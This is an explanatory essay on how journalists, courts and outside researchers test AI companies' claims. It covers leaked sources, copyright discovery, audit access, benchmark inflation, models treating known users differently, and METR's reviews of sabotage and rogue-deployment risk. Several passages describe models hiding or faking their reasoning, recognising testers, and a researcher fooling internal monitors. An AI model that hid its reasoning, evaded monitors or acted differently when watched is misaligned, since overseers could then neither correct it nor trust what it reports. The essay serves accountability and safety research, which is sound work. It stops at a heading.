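Having two dozen sources makes it very unlikely that one resentful person invented the story, as long as they did not all hear it from the same colleague. It says much less about how common a view is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than those who don't. The strength of the evidence therefore varies from one claim to the next within Mills's article:

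| Claim | What readers can already see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are debating whether to release, or even train, stronger models | Many separate accounts, along with named employees' posts and petitions | Little more is needed |
| Unreleased models are far stronger than public ones | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unreleased Claude model, and hundreds of mathematical solutions from an unreleased OpenAI model | Running the public and unreleased models on the same tasks |
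| Many employees doubt that these models can be released safely | The sources' estimate | A confidential staff survey |
| The strongest models hide or fake their reasoning | The sources' descriptions | Test records showing how often it happens, and in which model |

Sources' motives are also hard to judge. An employee who says a model is too dangerous to release is also saying that it is very powerful, which may please investors. But most employees at these companies own shares and could lose money if releases slow down, so a warning can also go against the source's interests. A reporter who knows the source can weigh these motives, but readers have to trust the reporter's judgement.

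Even when a source is named, journalists may lack evidence that the source's claims are right. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* recounts that days after Coxon resigned, the investor David Sacks asked on the podcast *All-In*, "what evidence has he brought forward that we didn't have?" The question is fair, although Sacks is an ally of President Trump and opposes heavy regulation of AI. Coxon was reporting what people inside the company believe. Colleagues who agreed in public confirmed that they believe it, but their agreement does little to show that the belief is right. In 2024 the documents provided most of Piper's evidence, and nobody has yet given the press comparable records about the strongest models.

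### Documents that come out in court

A lawsuit can force a company to produce records that it would not give a reporter. In the discovery stage of an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Most of this material stays private, but the public sees some of it when a party quotes it in a court filing, often only after a judge unseals the filing.

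The biggest source of such documents on OpenAI is a copyright case. The Authors Guild sued the company in September 2023, and the New York Times sued it and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar suits went to one judge, Sidney Stein, in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The central question is whether training a model on books and articles without permission counts as "fair use", an exception in American copyright law. OpenAI and Microsoft say it does, because the models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say it is unlicensed copying to build a competing product.

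A joint filing by the New York Times and other news organisations became public on 17 September 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that the filing quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, writing internally that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". It also cites testimony from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that people can get information from chatbots without visiting the source.

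The filing also includes a detail about training data, the subject on which developers disclose least. *OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions” After Feeding Model Journalists’ Work* (Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI obtained more than 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 through a research collection licensed only for non-commercial use. It is harder for a company to refuse to name its data sources to a judge than to withhold them from a transparency index and score zero.

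Court documents still need careful reading. In the most widely repeated quotation, reported in Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* and elsewhere, Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the use of news articles for training "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Walker quotes a longer passage with the same words, in which Hecht predicts that "millions of people around the world will soon consider" it a theft. A prediction about public opinion is a weaker admission than the short version suggests. Hecht was less ambiguous when he wrote that the plan to scrape news made "a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Moren's *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (2026).

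The publishers' lawyers chose these passages to win a case, so they had no reason to include messages in which someone at OpenAI argued the opposite. A reporter can partly correct for this by reading the defendants' filings too, and by checking each quotation against the original exhibit where the judge has released it. One employee's opinion also does not bind the company, and outside experts disagree about how much the documents matter. The privacy consultant Alan Chapell said that Turley's wording probably destroys the fair use defence. An unnamed lawyer called the material damaging but not decisive, noting that courts have still treated some AI training as transformative. Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial.

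Discovery also depends on the company keeping its records and admitting that they exist. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their work. These accusations come from an opponent in the case, but if they are true, a court order was not enough to bring the evidence out promptly.

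Disputes between companies reveal other records. Rocket Drew of The Information, a technology news site, reported that Elon Musk had talked to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about a bid for OpenAI. Meta was then arguing that it should not have to hand over documents about those communications. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, Drew gave daily updates from it on The Information's *TITV*.

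### A lawsuit about the strongest models

The copyright case is about training data, so it gives the publishers little reason to ask how capable or dangerous OpenAI's newest models are. A suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 bears much more directly on that question. Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models.

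The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. When the article was published, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

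So far, reporters have learned little from the suit, because the complaint draws on reported cyberattacks and public warnings from the companies' leaders. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could ask for internal safety tests, incident records and the companies' estimates of how much AI is speeding up their research. They could also question under oath the people who ran the tests Mills's sources described.

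Before they can obtain internal documents, private plaintiffs under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property, which is not straightforward for a group worried about a future catastrophe. The companies would probably argue that their test results are trade secrets, or that publishing them would help attackers. The judge could then let only the lawyers and their experts see the most sensitive material, and a settlement could leave it permanently sealed. The process would also be slow. Thirty-three months passed between the New York Times's complaint and the unsealing of the September filing. At that pace, the first internal documents from the Public Citizen suit would appear in August 2029, several generations of models from now.

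### What holds reporters back

Confidentiality agreements are still the main barrier. In 2024 OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising a company. It kept its ordinary confidentiality agreements, which are standard in the industry and stop people from revealing a company's secrets. A former employee can therefore call a company reckless but may not be free to share the test result that shows it. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but a worker has to know which ones before talking to a reporter.

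Companies can also reward friendly coverage with interviews and early access, and they need sceptical reporters less than they used to. OpenAI bought the technology talk show *TBPN* in the spring of 2026 for more than $100 million, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The magazine describes podcasts made by and for people in the industry, including one from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI. These shows can get technically informed guests to talk at length, which has some value for the public, but they have little reason to press executives who don't want to answer. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, a *TBPN* host said that fear also brings "an opportunity for commercial solutions".

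Technical difficulty makes reporters more dependent on the companies. A reporter who receives an impressive test score has to find out what the test measures and whether the model could have seen the answers in training, and most developers do not publish enough to tell. The reporter can ask an independent expert, but the expert has usually not seen the internal-only model either. Even public material takes time to read. By November 2026 the docket in the copyright case had more than 2,300 numbered documents, and Stein had just approved 56 briefs from outside groups. A newsroom with one or two people on AI cannot read all of that and also cover the week's launches, so it may well build its story around a well-chosen quotation from a press release.

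Some AI reporters now have technical training. Drew studied computer science and economics, and worked at a trading firm and at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, before joining The Information. Drew's profile there lists a number on the encrypted app Signal for private contact. In December 2026, Drew and Jared Perlo of NBC News discussed the barriers they face on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Lawfare credited their reporting with helping lawmakers and regulators keep track of the field.

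Drew's post also raises the question of who pays for AI journalism. The profile describes Drew as a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that uses donations to support reporters in newsrooms. Critics worry that donors who fear AI will pay for frightening stories. Tarbell responds to this concern, as most donor-funded journalism does, with a firewall under which editors choose and edit the stories and donors have no say. This deals with interference in particular articles but does less about selection, because a funder can influence coverage just by choosing fellows who already share its concerns. The stories listed on Drew's profile include one on a training technique at OpenAI and another on the human operators behind many robots. Neither subject is obviously alarmist, but a few headlines from one reporter aren't enough to establish whether the funding tilts coverage.

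Publishers also have financial ties to the companies. Vox Media announced a licensing deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, twelve days after Piper's first story, and Axios announced a partnership with the company in January 2025. Such deals give publishers a reason not to offend a customer, although Axios still ran both of its reports on unhappy staff. The New York Times has the opposite conflict because it covers a company it is suing. If it wins, publishers could also gain more leverage in licensing talks, as Abu-Fadel notes. Readers need to know about these relationships, and reporters can disclose them.

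Casey Newton (2026) states at the top of his column *What was Hard Fork?* that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The same kind of notice appears above Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, an exclusive about Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other jobs and made its leader "chief futurist". The notice lets readers decide how far to discount the story. Other reporters could also confirm this story easily because it concerned named people and their jobs.

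Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen at Oxford's Reuters Institute examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Those figures predate ChatGPT and cover one country, so they are a poor guide to industry's share of coverage today. The categories are also less useful now, because they would count both a company's spokesperson and the two dozen worried insiders who spoke to Mills as industry sources.

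## What can researchers check without the company's help?

Anyone with an account on a commercial AI service can ask a model the same question a thousand times, change one word and measure how the answers change. Reporters rarely get evidence like that from interviews or leaked memos. Independent researchers can run these tests without asking permission, but only on models the developer has chosen to make available to them.

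### From downloads to rented models

In the late 2010s, researchers could download many of the leading language models. Google published BERT in 2018 along with its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages during 2019. Anyone with the right hardware could examine the inner workings of these models, retrain them and keep copies. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the weights. Users sent text to the company's servers through a paid interface and got text back.

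A company can withdraw any version of a rented model whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company can then repeat experiments on that version. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, a model that writes code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers.

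Users also see less of how a rented model reaches its answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but showed users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI cited competition as one reason, since rivals could train their own models on the full text. Anthropic also shows only summaries of the reasoning from recent Claude Sonnet models.

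Some models never reach ordinary customers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The restriction kept a capable hacking tool away from attackers, but also from most of the academics who might have tested Anthropic's claims about it. Researchers can still download strong models from companies such as DeepSeek, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models.

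### The risk of losing an account

Much safety research consists of getting a model to do what its developer forbids, such as giving dangerous instructions or copying a film still. That usually breaks the terms of service, which let the company close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who was testing whether its product reproduced copyrighted images. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company made it hard to open new accounts by also blocking credit cards and email addresses.

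Lawsuits are a more remote threat. American law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get around technical locks on copyrighted works. OpenAI has already made a related argument against the New York Times, alleging that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking when it asked a court to dismiss part of the paper's copyright case.

Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who respond by choosing milder subjects, for instance by testing text instead of images, or by showing their results only to close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway. It leaves out those who gave up, so it can't show how much work the rules prevented.

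The paper proposes that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith, report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep a dangerous finding confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer an independent appeal if it did. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for outside studies of Meta's social media data.

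Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards, so anyone who misused a finding would lose it. They also want someone other than the company to judge good faith, because Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves. However, a company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and some images are illegal to generate for any purpose.

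OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. Companies have since put more effort into bounties, payments for finding specified flaws. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that reliably defeated its safeguards across many subjects. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar way around its safeguards against biological misuse, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt.

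A bounty gives some researchers permission and money, but the company chooses the question and may control publication. Southen's question about copyrighted images would not have fitted either programme. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing technical locks. The Office refused in October 2024, partly because an exemption would not remove account suspensions and similar obstacles, which come from the companies' own rules.

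### What prompts and replies leave out

A researcher whose account is safe still has only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to judging a computer program without reading its code. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the tester has to guess which ones matter. Testing this way can prove that a fault exists but cannot rule one out, even after a thousand good replies. The tester also cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

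Further access allows different kinds of work, most of which outsiders can do only on downloadable models:

| Access | What it adds | Can outsiders get it without help? |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | Partial internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, to guide a search for harmful inputs | Sometimes, through the paid interface |
| White-box | Faster and stronger attacks, study of the model's internal workings, and further training to bring out hidden abilities | Only for downloadable models |
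| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results | Only what the company publishes or a court releases |

White-box access lets a researcher calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, instead of trying changes at random. This often produces strings of apparent nonsense that defeat a model's safeguards and that no human tester would think of typing. Retraining helps because models trained to refuse harmful requests often keep the underlying knowledge, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can bring it out.

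Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show the value of internal evidence. An auditor with black-box access can test whether a model panders to users' politics only by collecting conversations and looking for pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who have said they are conservative and users who have said they are liberal. If no method can find a difference, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to users' politics.

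Information from outside the model helps auditors decide what to test. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people wrote the training examples can test for biases that group might have passed on. The auditor can also read the company's test results to see what the company has already tried, and its records to see what it did about the problems it found.

Others put more weight on black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and says it works on any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets and measures how the system will behave in use. Google went further while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Black-box testing is a good way to check that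 a model can do something, because one success is enough. But most safety claims amount to saying that a model cannot or will not do something, which black-box testing is poor at checking.

Researchers can get around the restriction by developing attacks on a downloadable model, since these often work on closed models too. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. But when an attack fails to transfer, the researcher learns very little about the closed model's own weaknesses.

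### How a benchmark score can mislead

Developers usually support capability claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A model's score can rise considerably if its training data includes some of those questions. For example, a model that can really solve half of a 100-question test but has memorised the answers to 30 of the questions will score about 65 instead of 50. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the test questions.

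Outsiders can check for this by writing new questions. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI did so in 2024 for a popular test of primary-school arithmetic, matching the difficulty of the original questions. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models' scores hardly dropped. The method is slow because people have to write and check every question, then start again once the new questions reach the internet.

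Choosing which result to report can raise a score without any memorisation. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model that are equally good, each with an even chance of getting any question right. On a 100-question test each should score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points from luck alone. If the developer tests them privately and publishes only the best result, the expected published score rises with the number of versions:

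| Versions tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 10 | 58 |
| 27 | 60 |

A single version has about a 3% chance of scoring 60 or more. With ten versions, the chance that at least one does is 25%. On a fresh set of questions, the highest-scoring version's expected score would still be 50.

On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 downloadable models together had received 30%. A company can use such data to train its models to win more votes on the site.

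The site's operators disputed the paper's figures. They said that any developer could test models before release, that they published scores only for models a company released, and that a company's variants are not equally good. My table assumes that the variants are equally good. If they differ, the table would exaggerate the effect, because choosing the winner partly means choosing a better model. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

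At the launch of Llama 4, Meta advertised second place on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental" version that it had tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they changed their rules. Outsiders could expose the difference because they could run the released weights and compare the two versions' answers.

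A developer may also have a stake in the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. At the time of the announcement, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

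Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the group should have been more open. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding some back for independent checks. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Customers could not buy the system that had scored 25%, but the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. The public model was a different version, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have let its own model compute for longer.

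### When a model recognises the tester

Even with new questions and no hidden variants, who is asking can affect the result. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which automatically gives the model the email address on a user's Anthropic account. They used 280 real or invented identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

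For each user identity, the researchers gave a Claude Sonnet model about 100 items from each of four tasks. The model had to predict its own behaviour in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, or respond to a request on the edge of what it should refuse. The researchers changed only the information about the user, so the differences in the averages come from the user's identity or from chance.

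The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower out of ten. The effects for individuals were much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points. The model also showed suspicion of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often than average and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. For the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, it showed suspicion 14 points more often than average and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Two people running the same test under those names could publish rates of help 21 points apart.

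Picking the most extreme of 280 people exaggerates their effects, just as picking the best of 27 models does. But luck would typically move one person's average confidence by only about 0.45 points, so it can't explain a fall of 5.0. The pattern also appeared in a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, where 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

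The study provides less evidence about how common such effects are, because the researchers ran a pilot first and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect. They found no clear effect in more objective tasks, such as deciding whether a model had cheated. The model also did not give well-known people fewer outright refusals. Zhong and colleagues consider the behaviour fairly harmless so far and almost certainly an accident of training.

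Outside testers may not see how a model behaves in real use. Many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they may miss how a model treats a real politician or executive. A well-known evaluator who logs in under a work address may see behaviour that ordinary customers do not. Testers can use an ordinary name, but files or even writing style may still give clues to their identity.

Researchers used to learn more from reading a model's reasoning. In the 24-model comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 30% of the reasoning the team examined, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce: "For newer models, that's actually no longer visible." For Claude Sonnet, the researchers had only Anthropic's summaries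 of the reasoning, so they could not rule out that the full text mentioned the user's identity.

Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic warns in its alignment research that they may then behave differently than they would in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect them. That would require records of ordinary use, which only the company holds. Steinhardt doubts that random samples would be enough, because they don't reveal new problems before they happen.

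### Claims that come with their own proof

Mathematics avoids many of these difficulties because a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI publicly posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

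According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reader only needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, which usually takes far less time than following the whole argument. Mathematicians have to check the other 400 or so by reading the proofs themselves.

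The proofs show that the theorems are true, and they leave little doubt that the model is extraordinarily capable. They don't show how reliable it is or how much computing time each solution took. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. On those figures, it made progress on about 9%. An outsider can check every published success but has to rely on OpenAI for the number of failures. Computing time matters because a model that needs a data centre for a week is useful to fewer people than one that needs it for an hour.

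Few other capability claims allow this kind of check. A working attack on a piece of software comes close, because a security team can test it on a copy of the software, though publishing the attack could help criminals. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a claim that a model makes researchers twice as productive.

### Working from partial figures

Sometimes a company publishes a few internal numbers, and outsiders can work out more from them than the company says. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes measurements of how well the company's base models predict text. A base model has gone through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives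 the correct next token a probability of one in four every time has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more. He wants companies to adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

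Two days later METR published Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), which used the data to fit two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

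Outside researchers can easily repeat the calculation, but they cannot repeat the measurements because OpenAI tested the models on its own private code. In an interview excerpted in notes titled *GPT 4.5*, one of its staff explained that the company's code makes a very good test because "we know [it] is not out there", so the models cannot have trained on it.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other doubts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured progress might have produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the earlier models' progress would look slower than it was and the later acceleration would look larger. Mowshowitz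 still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

Even an accurate loss figure leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Models can therefore improve quickly while loss stays flat, and a sudden fall in loss does not necessarily bring an equally sudden gain in ability.

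Public test scores give a mixed picture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception, a set of unusual programming tasks, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss data does not appear in two broad capability indices. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

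Researchers can measure an acceleration more easily than they can explain it. AI may be speeding up OpenAI's research, but a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and may not last. The timing fits both explanations, and researchers cannot distinguish between them using the published data.

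The same difficulty arises with METR's estimate, from inside Anthropic, that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent speed-up in the company's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, brought the share below half without seeing any confidential material. The argument uses a simple model in which progress depends on research labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

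progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress rises by 46%. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add computing power as AI made its staff more productive, so some of the speed-up comes from the extra computing power. Anthropic could help test this by publishing how much its computing power for research has grown.

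Outsiders can also be badly wrong about computing power. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable at the time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that disclosing this would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, but that the subject had become too important to keep secret.

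Outside estimates of how much computation went into training a model often start from what the model can do or how many chips its developer owns. If the developer finds more efficient methods, both can make the estimate too high. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had already made a better model with less computation by putting more of its effort into the training that follows pretraining.

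Kaplan's correction implies that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than outsiders thought. That is itself a kind of capability claim, and nobody outside the company can check it from what Anthropic published. In a reply on LessWrong to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that because the correction says "most", Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, and those are the models whose training compute outsiders would most like to know.

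## What do evaluators learn when a company lets them in?

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or measure how fast a company's research is moving unless the company lets them in. In October 2025 METR was reviewing drafts of a single Anthropic risk report, and a year later it was finishing eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data.

### Reading the argument before publication

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

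For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on and asked it to confirm them. In follow-up questions, METR asked, among other things, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report.

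METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by instinct, without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to catch, though METR thought this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities. The review also improved Anthropic's report. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones because Anthropic had addressed many of them.

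In this exercise, METR judged an argument Anthropic had framed, using mostly evidence Anthropic had collected. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar way in March 2026, again with access to the unredacted text and other internal material.

### Inside four companies

METR's pilot assessment of February and March 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR framed this question itself. Each company gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

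METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Models at the time had to write out their thinking to plan anything so difficult, and the company's monitors could read what they wrote, so METR judged that the trick would be very hard for those models. That judgment would not apply to a model that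 hides its reasoning, as Mills's sources say the strongest internal models now sometimes do.

### A missing answer

In May 2026 METR published its review of what Anthropic wrote in its February risk report about Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had based its conclusion that the risk was very low partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model.

METR found that the survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, a mistake that someone reading only the company's summary of the results could not have noticed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on other evidence that Anthropic had not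 published, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own later tests supported the conclusion, as did the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. An evaluator who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved the report without questioning its evidence.

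METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of that research by itself. By the autumn this had become the main question.

### When the tests get too easy

Meanwhile, METR's own tests were becoming less informative. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, although it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. Testers can estimate the limit of a model's ability when it fails most of the hardest tasks, but METR could not find that limit for Mythos 5. It judged the model to be roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported this.

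Anthropic had the same problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company kept its "low" rating of the risk from automated research but was less confident in it because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. The company's figures cover far more than an outsider could test in two weeks, but the outsider has to trust that they are accurate and complete.

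### Eleven weeks with internal data

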